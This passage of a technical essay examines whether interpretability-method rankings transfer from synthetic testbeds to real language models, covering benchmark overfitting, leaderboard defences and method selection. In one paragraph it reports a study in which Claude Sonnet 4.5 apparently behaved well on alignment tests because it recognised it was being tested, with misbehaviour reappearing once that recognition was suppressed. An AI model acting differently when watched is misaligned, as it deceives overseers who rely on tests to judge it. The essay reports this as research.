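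How tuning affects a ranking depends on whether all methods are tuned equally. If the developers of methods A and B each try 20 variants, both scores rise by about the same amount. But authors usually tune their own method more than the baselines. If A is the best of 20 variants and B is an equally good method scored once, A beats B by the usual 95% margin (1.96 × √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score) about 21% of the time. If A were also scored only once, this would happen 2.5% of the time.

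The false gain is smaller when the variants' errors are correlated, as they usually are when similar variants are tested on the same questions. If the correlation is r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.8, the best of 20 variants exceeds the average by only 0.84σ.

### Held-out data and limits on submissions

The simplest defence is to choose the variant on one set of examples and report its score on another. If the noise comes from random seeds in the evaluation, rescoring the winner with a new seed also works. Both methods remove the bias because the luck that helped the variant win does not affect its new score.

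Held-out data provides this protection only while its scores don't influence the next variant. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, therefore splits its hidden test labels into two parts. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the competition, and scores on the other determine the final ranking.

The test set also has to be large enough. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points on 50 questions, but only 0.4 points on 10,000. If errors are independent, the top scorer among 20 equally good entries therefore appears about 11 points better than average on the small set and 0.7 points better on the large one.

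Limiting submissions slows overfitting but doesn't stop it. Two submissions a week still add up to about a hundred in a year. Cutting submissions from 100 to 20 lowers E(m) only from 2.51 to 1.87, which reduces the false gain by about a quarter.

A participant who combines information from many submissions can inflate their score much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions to a leaderboard with 4,000 labels produce a final entry with about 61% accuracy on those labels but still 50% on any other data.

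This can happen without anyone intending an attack. Someone follows much the same procedure if they randomly change a circuit's edge scores, submit each version, and average the ones that did well.

### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder rule, limits what a leaderboard reveals. The leaderboard displays a new submission's loss (its error, so lower is better) only if it is lower than the participant's best displayed loss by more than a fixed step η, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it displays the old best again. With a step of 0.01 and a previous best of 0.300, a submission with a loss of 0.295 leaves the displayed loss unchanged, while one with a loss of 0.287 appears as 0.29.

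For losses between 0 and 1, the displayed value can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions someone makes. Most submissions reveal only that they were not clearly better, so there is little information to exploit. Let n be the number of test examples and k the number of submissions. With a suitable step, the leaderboard's largest error is at most on the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

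Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with √(k/n), so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the error by ten but barely changes the Ladder's bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

A second version of the rule sets the step automatically. It calculates the difference in loss between the new submission and the previous best on every test example, takes the standard deviation s of those differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. This corresponds to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or for submissions that depend on earlier scores. In their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version still showed only a small bias.

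The Ladder would need changes for a circuit-discovery benchmark. Its theory assumes that a score is an average over test examples, but CPR and CMD are built from ratios of averages. An organiser could instead estimate the step by resampling the test examples. The guarantee is also useless for very small test sets. With 50 examples and 100 submissions, the expression above is about 0.55, and the loss can't exceed 1.

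*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed under the Ladder leaderboard mechanism grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A research field is a little like one participant with many accounts, because laboratories read each other's papers and build on whichever method scored best. Limiting each team's submissions doesn't prevent this shared reuse of the test data.

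### Designs that suit a testbed's quirks

If a method's design suits an artificial property of a synthetic testbed, researchers can't detect this by testing on new examples from the same testbed, because those examples share the property. The testbed can therefore rank the wrong method highest even with unlimited new data.

Small gradients are one such property. The InterpBench results suggest that a very confident model can have tiny gradients on most prompts, so a few prompts dominate EAP's average. A developer might fix this by dividing each prompt's edge scores by the largest score on that prompt. The invented example below has one true edge, one false edge, and three prompts for each model.

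| Edge scores (true, false) | Testbed | Natural model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.06, 0.07 | 1.00, 0.10 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Plain average | 0.021, 0.023 | 0.34, 0.05 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.70 |

On the testbed, prompt 1 is unusual and dominates the plain average, and the developer's rescaling corrects the order of the edges. On the natural model, the scores on prompts 2 and 3 are small because the model hardly uses the circuit there. Rescaling amplifies the noise in those scores and ranks the false edge first.

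Independent features could mislead SAE developers in a similar way. Features fire independently in the synthetic data that Korznikov and colleagues built, so two latents that often fire together probably reflect a mistake, such as one latent responding to part of another's feature. A penalty on correlated latents would help there. But concepts in real text are often correlated, as "nurse" and "hospital" are.

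Suppose each of these two concepts appears in 10% of texts, and both appear in 5%. If they were independent, both would appear in only 1%. To remove the correlation, the "nurse" latent would have to not activate in about 4.4% of texts, all of which contain both concepts, so it would miss 44% of the texts about nurses. On independent data, the same penalty would cause no such misses.

Researchers can detect this kind of fit by varying the suspected property and leaving everything else unchanged. They could generate features with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and see whether the new SAE keeps its lead. For circuits, they could train several semi-synthetic models to different levels of confidence. If the lead disappears as the testbed becomes more like a natural model, it probably depended on the artificial property.

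### The reuse of indirect object identification and GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small in 2022, and Conmy and colleagues used it to test ACDC in 2023. In 2024, Hsu and colleagues used it to test CD-T, O'Neill and Bui to test their SAE-based method, and Hanna and colleagues to test EAP-IG. Miller and colleagues used it to study faithfulness scores, and Gupta and colleagues trained a semi-synthetic model to perform the same task. Mueller and colleagues list further studies of the task, including work on SAEs and on whether different tasks share components.

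The choice of model also narrows the choice of task. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got 92% of the indirect object sentences right, but at most 9% of the arithmetic, object-colour or science questions. A circuit for a task the model can't do isn't very informative, so researchers who keep using GPT-2 small will tend to return to the same few tasks.

Testbeds can be narrow in the same way. The semi-synthetic model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also performs indirect object identification. If methods have become specialised for this task, they could do well on both the testbed and GPT-2 small, and the agreement would look like successful transfer.

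Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can encourage improvements that apply only to a narrow range of data. They therefore added two tasks that few or no researchers had studied to two familiar ones, indirect object identification and arithmetic. One of the added tasks consists of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the other of school science questions in an easier and a harder set.

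The ranking of methods on the familiar tasks predicts their ranking on the new ones fairly well. Seven methods have CMD scores on every task with Llama-3.1 8B. The rank correlations below, calculated from those scores, compare indirect object identification with the other tasks.

| Task | Spearman's ρ with indirect object identification |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.94 |
| Object colours | 0.92 |
| Science, easier | 0.81 |
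| Science, harder | 0.78 |

This is mild evidence that the field has not badly overfitted to one task. With seven methods, however, the interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.04 to 0.97. Much of the agreement also comes from NAP, NAP-IG and information flow routes, which take the last three places on every task. The order of the other four methods is less stable. The version of EAP-IG that moves activations ties for second place on indirect object identification, but comes last of the four on the harder science questions, behind both versions of plain EAP.

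Lower correlations on the science questions wouldn't prove overfitting either, because those questions are harder and may involve more of the model. A better test would use new tasks about as difficult as the familiar ones, such as other simple grammatical patterns that GPT-2 small can complete.

### Public and private scores on the same benchmark

Mueller and colleagues also provide separate data for each stage of development. Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set, and can check them on a public test set. To enter the leaderboard, they upload their circuits or edge scores, which the organisers evaluate on a private test set.

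The leaderboard shows scores on the private set, so researchers can still adapt to it through repeated submissions. Kaggle competitions, by contrast, hold back part of the data until the end. The private set also contains the same tasks and models as the public one, so testing on it can't show whether a method is specialised for them.

The table gives CPR (higher is better) for three methods. The number before each slash comes from Mueller and colleagues' main results, which appear to use the public set, and the number after it comes from the private set.

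| Task and model | Questions per test set | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Information flow routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 10,000 | 2.01 / 2.07 | 1.82 / 1.85 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Object colours, Llama-3.1 | 50 | 1.09 / 1.09 | 1.34 / 1.40 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Science, easier, Llama-3.1 | 1,188 | 1.04 / 1.05 | 0.71 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.37 |
| Science, harder, Llama-3.1 | 586 | 0.98 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.47 |

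Across all methods, tasks and models, 75 of 86 CPR scores differ by at most 0.10 between the public and private sets. Six of the 11 larger differences are on the science questions with Llama-3.1. The other five are on indirect object identification, where three scores are higher on the private set and two are lower. Overfitting to the public set should instead make private scores consistently worse.

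The CMD scores suggest a problem with the private CPR figures for the harder science questions, which make this task look like a large exception. On CPR, information flow routes goes from last of seven methods to first, and both versions of EAP-IG fall almost to the random baseline of 0.25. For any set of circuits, however, CMD is at least 1 − CPR. The private CMD of EAP-IG with inputs is 0.22, so the circuits behind it must have a CPR of at least 0.78. Mueller and colleagues chose a separate set of circuits for a high CPR, and it would be strange if those reached only 0.31.

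Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 0.98 for the same method and task, also on the private set. This matches the figure that appears to come from the public set, so one of the two papers may have mislabelled its results. An error in evaluation or reporting therefore seems more likely than overfitting.

Another large gap looks like a misprint. On indirect object identification with Qwen-2.5, the CMD of information flow routes falls from 0.62 to 0.24, while its CPR hardly changes, from 0.38 to 0.36. This method never gives an edge a negative score, so choosing edges by value for CPR or by absolute value for CMD produces the same circuits. A CPR of 0.36 then requires a CMD of at least 0.64, so the reported 0.24 is impossible.

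The object-colour scores are surprisingly stable between the public and private test sets, given that each has only 50 questions. The largest change in CPR for any method is 0.06. But this comparison leaves out any variation in finding the circuits. Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 0.79 for EAP-IG with activations on this task with Llama-3.1, while Mueller and colleagues report 1.40 on the private set. That difference is about ten times the largest change between the public and private sets. Neither paper explains it, but the training set has only 110 questions, so a repeated search could plausibly find different circuits.

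### How rankings survive new test sets in machine learning

Image classification provides better evidence about test-set reuse, because researchers tuned models on the same images for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks, following the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

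Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error into three parts. If L_S and L_S′ are its errors on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its errors on the wider populations of images behind them, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the populations, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is about one percentage point, far too small to explain the drop.

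To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models have had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so overfitting should make their gains shrink on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the relation was approximately

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

Two models with old accuracies of 95% and 97% would score about 87.9% and 91.2% on the new images, so the gap grows from 2 points to 3.4. The slope on ImageNet was 1.11, so gaps there grew less. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation to the original test set was probably not the main cause of the drop. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

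Competitions give similar results. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs and colleagues, also found little overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt used a dataset of ImageNet's size with very different contents. The main ImageNet architectures kept the same ranking when retrained on it.

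Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why reusing a test set can be harmless. Researchers who use it only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best are effectively following the Ladder rule, so small accidental improvements have little influence on what they try next.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) shows that which method appears best can change with the choice of tasks in a benchmark. This is consistent with the findings of Recht and colleagues, who kept the task and the score fixed and changed only the images.

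### Which evidence carries over to interpretability

The results from image classification apply best when an interpretability benchmark replaces a large set of test examples but keeps the same models, tasks and score. The close agreement between most public and private circuit scores fits this pattern. There has also been less opportunity to overfit, because only three teams entered the 2025 circuit-discovery competition, compared with 200 in the photo contest.

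Moving from a testbed to a natural model is a much larger change, and the metric often changes too, so *The Benchmark Lottery* is a better guide here than *ImageNot*. *ImageNot* gives some reason to hope that rankings can survive large changes in data, but it used the same kind of task and the same metric on both datasets. That metric, accuracy, was also what the researchers wanted to improve, whereas most interpretability scores are proxies.

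Rankings are also more stable when the methods differ more. The CIFAR-10 models ranged from about 83% to 98% accuracy, so small disturbances rarely changed their order. In Chanin's comparisons, rankings by different SAEBench scores had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Someone comparing small variations on one architecture could therefore get almost any winner by choosing a different score.

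These studies make overfitting in interpretability plausible, but they don't demonstrate it. Chanin's measurements show that picking the best of many variants can produce a false gain, but they don't show that this explains any published method's lead. The warning from Mueller and colleagues about familiar tasks is also an inference. The encoder that Chanin's AI agent developed on SynthSAEBench comes closest to a demonstration, because it brought no clear benefit on language models, though those tests were noisy.

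Showing directly that test-set reuse inflates scores would require a record of how many variants each team tried and a new, unused test set. If scores dropped most on the new set for the most heavily tuned methods, reuse would be the likely cause. Leaderboard organisers could begin collecting this evidence by saving every submission, including the unsuccessful ones, and rescoring them all once a year on new examples.

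## Choosing a method when rankings may not transfer

Someone choosing an interpretability method can use testbeds to reject weak candidates or to pick the best one, or can choose without testbeds. People who build testbeds mostly defend using them to reject methods. Other researchers prefer to judge methods by their results on real tasks.

### The elimination argument

Gupta and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, both argue that a method which fails on their testbeds is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument holds only if the testbed is at least as easy *for that method* as a real language model. An experiment can show that the method fails on the testbed, but the claim that the testbed is at least as easy is mostly an assumption, based on its small size and simple structure.

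A simple testbed can still be hard for a particular method. For example, InterpBench's tiny gradients may make it hard for EAP. Anyone who had used Mueller and colleagues' testbed to reject methods would have rejected exact patching, which ranked first on GPT-2 small.

Korznikov and colleagues go further and claim that, for the SAEs that failed on their synthetic data, "a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty". Their own results contradict this. BatchTopK recovered far more features when feature frequencies varied widely, which they call the more realistic case, than when all features were equally common.

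Their data may also be harder for an SAE than a language model's activations. It has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so by a rough calculation a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. SynthSAEBench's figure of 0.15 may be closer to a language model's, and an SAE that fails at 0.36 might work at 0.15.

A testbed can also lack something that a method needs. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on InterpBench because each model performs only one task and has too few features for superposition. An SAE's failure there would be weak evidence about its value on a language model.

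Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows which number of features, level of correlation or degree of overlap would match a language model. Without these values, nobody can be sure that a testbed is easier than a natural model, so the lower-bound claim is also weaker.

How much a failure should count depends on how often good methods fail on the testbed. Suppose half of all candidate methods work on natural models, and 80% of those that don't work also fail on the testbed. If only 2% of working methods fail on the testbed, a method that fails has a 2% chance of working anyway:

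0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.024.

If the testbed has a quirk that makes 30% of working methods fail, the chance that a method works despite failing there rises to 27%. If the method fails on two such testbeds with unrelated quirks, the chance falls to 12%. A second failure on a testbed with the same quirk lowers the chance much less, because the same working methods would tend to fail on both.

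The argument also requires a definition of failure. No SAE recovers SynthSAEBench's features perfectly, so a definition that required perfect recovery would reject them all. A safer rule is to reject a method only if it both does no better than a random control and likely fails for a reason that also applies to the target model. This rule does not rank the remaining methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend developing SAEs on synthetic data and then validating the promising ones on language-model benchmarks.

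### Choosing by results on real tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues for using real tasks. The team recommends starting with a goal that matters for AI safety and choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They then try every plausible method, starting with ones that take little effort, such as prompting and linear probes.

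The team's main evidence is their work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They found architectures with lower reconstruction error, but could not tell how much a given reduction in error mattered. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They now recommend SAEs for discovering unexpected things about a model, and purpose-built datasets for studying something already identified.

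Nanda and colleagues also discuss Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This was a useful result on a current model that no testbed ranking could have provided. SAEs did no better than this simple steering method.

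But success on a task doesn't show that the explanation behind it is true. In the Sonnet case, the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. One way would be to subtract the same direction in situations that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour rose there too, the subtraction would be doing more than keeping the model from recognising a test.

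They also warn that methods can overfit to a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They hold work on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours to a higher standard, because the findings may reflect quirks that don't generalise. Proxy tasks have a similar problem, since success on today's models has to carry over to future ones.

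*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises this approach for combining two aims, understanding a model and improving a metric. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than black-box methods, yet they have to beat those methods on the same metric. The essay argues that, over time, the metric determines which research continues, even when other work would have taught people more about models. Its main example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers concede that the description can include structure the activations don't contain.

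The essay concludes that researchers should commit to either understanding or the metric. That seems too strong, because a proxy task can test understanding. Nanda and colleagues suggest using a hypothesis to predict the effect of a new intervention and then checking the prediction. A testbed can similarly check whether methods that succeed on a task also give true explanations in at least one known case. But for someone who only wants to change the behaviour, results on the target model should outweigh any testbed result.

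### A selection procedure

1. Name the use, and choose scores that fit it. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.
2. Choose two testbeds with different artificial features. A Tracr model and an InterpBench model built from the same program have very different weights, but neither has deliberate backup components, so together they can't show how a method handles backups.
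3. Include a random control and a perfect one. For circuits, these can be a random ordering of the edges and the true circuit.
4. Run at least five seeds. Retrain the testbed models as well as rerunning the methods.
5. Score each method in two ways, once against the ground truth and once with a score that also works on natural models.
6. Check the surviving methods on two natural models that can perform the task. Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 small may use different mechanisms from larger models, so it is a poor choice for one of the two if the target is large.
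7. Keep one task unseen until the choice is final.
8. Report the full table, including the methods that failed.

The random control should be as strong as possible. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions for their frozen decoder uniformly, the directions explained 43% of the variance in Gemma's activations. Directions drawn to match the activations' covariance explained 57%. Using only the weaker control would have made trained SAEs look better than they should. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend judging the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

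Strong controls can take a lot of compute. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training three seeds each of a new architecture and three frozen controls would take about 144 GPU-hours. On SynthSAEBench, training five seeds of the new architecture would take less than two GPU-hours.

### A worked decision

Suppose a team wants to stop an eight-billion-parameter model from agreeing with users who give a wrong answer to a sum. The team has 300 GPU-hours and plans to find and disable the edges responsible. The numbers in this example are invented.

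There are four candidate methods. *Greedy patching* removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does. *Single gradient* and *averaged gradient* work like EAP and EAP-IG, respectively. *Attention weights* scores an edge by how much attention the receiving head pays to the relevant position.

The team trains five models for each of two testbeds. Models in the *confident* testbed are almost certain of every answer and have no backups. Models in the *backup* testbed are less confident and have partial backups, so disabling one of a pair of edges lowers performance only slightly. *Removal* is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the team ablates a method's top edges, using as many edges as the true circuit has.

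| Method | Confident, AUROC | Confident, removal | Backup, AUROC | Backup, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True circuit | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Greedy patching | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Single gradient | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03, two averages over five seeds must differ by about 0.044 for noise to be an unlikely explanation. The removal score seems sound, because the true circuit does well on it in both testbeds. But the best method differs between the testbeds, and Kendall's τ between their rankings of the four methods is zero.

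The team eliminates attention weights because they can't be distinguished from the random order on any of the four scores. The team also has reason to expect the same failure on the target model, since an attention weight doesn't show whether the information affects the output.

Single gradient does badly on the confident testbed. The team suspects that a few prompts dominate its average there, and checks whether this also happens on the target. In the confident models, 2% of the prompts supply half of the total gradient, compared with 31% in the backup models and 27% in the target. The target doesn't share the problem that probably caused the failure, so the team is right to keep the method.

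Greedy patching does worse on the backup testbed because it drops one edge of each pair and leaves a working backup in the model. The team looks for backups in the target by ablating its most important heads separately and then together. The joint effect is 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, compared with 1.0 in the confident models and 1.9 in the backup models, so the target probably has backups. A single run of greedy patching on the target would also take 2,000 GPU-hours. The team drops the method for this job and reports that it did so because of the compute required, not because the method failed.

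If the team could afford no further tests, averaged gradient would be the safest choice even if all four methods were affordable. Let q be the probability that the target behaves like the confident testbed, with 1 − q for the backup testbed. The expected removal is then

- greedy patching: 0.41 + 0.47q
- averaged gradient: 0.72 + 0.12q
- single gradient: 0.75 − 0.63q.

Averaged gradient has the highest expected removal for any q between about 0.04 and 0.89, although it ranks first on neither testbed. The calculation assumes that the target resembles one of the two testbeds. That may be false, so the team should still test the target if it can.

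### When to spend the budget on the target model

One run on the target takes 1 GPU-hour for single gradient and 10 for averaged gradient, so five runs of each take 55 GPU-hours in total. The team also runs both methods on a one-billion-parameter model from another family, which takes about 6 GPU-hours. On natural models, the team ablates the top 1% of edges and checks that the model still answers ordinary sums correctly. It also tries a simple baseline, a line in the prompt telling the model to work out the sum for itself. The unseen task uses wrong answers about capital cities instead of sums.

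| Method | 1B model, removal | Target, removal | Target, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Single gradient | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Prompt | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Random edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the smallest reliable difference is about 0.07. The team chooses averaged gradient after seeing the first two columns, and the results on the unseen task support the choice. Single gradient isn't reliably better than the prompt on the target, and the prompt beats it on the unseen task. Without the prompt baseline, single gradient would have looked like a reasonable low-compute option.

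The testbeds were not worth the time if their only purpose was to reduce the number of candidate methods. Gupta and colleagues usually needed 1 to 8 hours to train a semi-synthetic model, so training ten models at 4 hours each would take 40 hours. Testing attention weights five times on the target would have taken perhaps 5 hours. The team had so few methods it could feasibly run that it could have tested them directly on the target.

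Testbeds become worthwhile when there are many candidates. Testing 30 variants of averaged gradient five times each would take 1,500 GPU-hours on the target, but very little time on small models. The team could use testbeds to cut the 30 variants to three or four, keeping those that do well on either testbed. Using ready-made models would also save the team from training its own, and all 86 InterpBench models are public.

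Some questions need a testbed whatever the budget. Experiments on the target model can show that disabling certain edges removes 61% of the behaviour, but not whether the remaining 39% comes from edges the method missed or from damage caused by the ablation itself. On the testbeds, researchers can disable the true circuit to estimate how much of the behaviour can be removed.

A third testbed would have been a bad use of the remaining budget here. It would have taken another 20 GPU-hours to train and could only have suggested which of two methods works better on the target, which the team could measure directly. Running greedy patching on the smaller natural model would have been even less useful, because the budget was too small to run the method on the target even if it ranked first.

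### What a paper should report

Readers can judge whether a ranking is likely to transfer only if a paper gives them enough detail. A paper that ranks interpretability methods should include:

- the intended use, and why each score suits it
- every method's score on every model and task, including poor results and runs that the authors abandoned
- the number of seeds, the spread between them, and which parts of the experiment changed with the seed
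- random and perfect controls for each score, with details of how the authors built them
- the ablation values, the rule for turning edge scores into circuits, and any settings tuned for one method only
- the number of variants tried for each method, and the data used to choose between them
- the testbed's known quirks, with the same properties measured on a natural model where possible
- rank correlations between testbeds and natural models, and between the natural models themselves, with their intervals
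- the compute each method needed, and whether any method is missing because of cost
- results from simple baselines such as prompting or a linear probe
- the task that the authors kept unseen, and whether they changed anything after looking at it.

Authors should also release the scores for individual prompts and edges. Other researchers could then apply a different metric or selection rule without rerunning the methods, and check whether the ranking stays the same.
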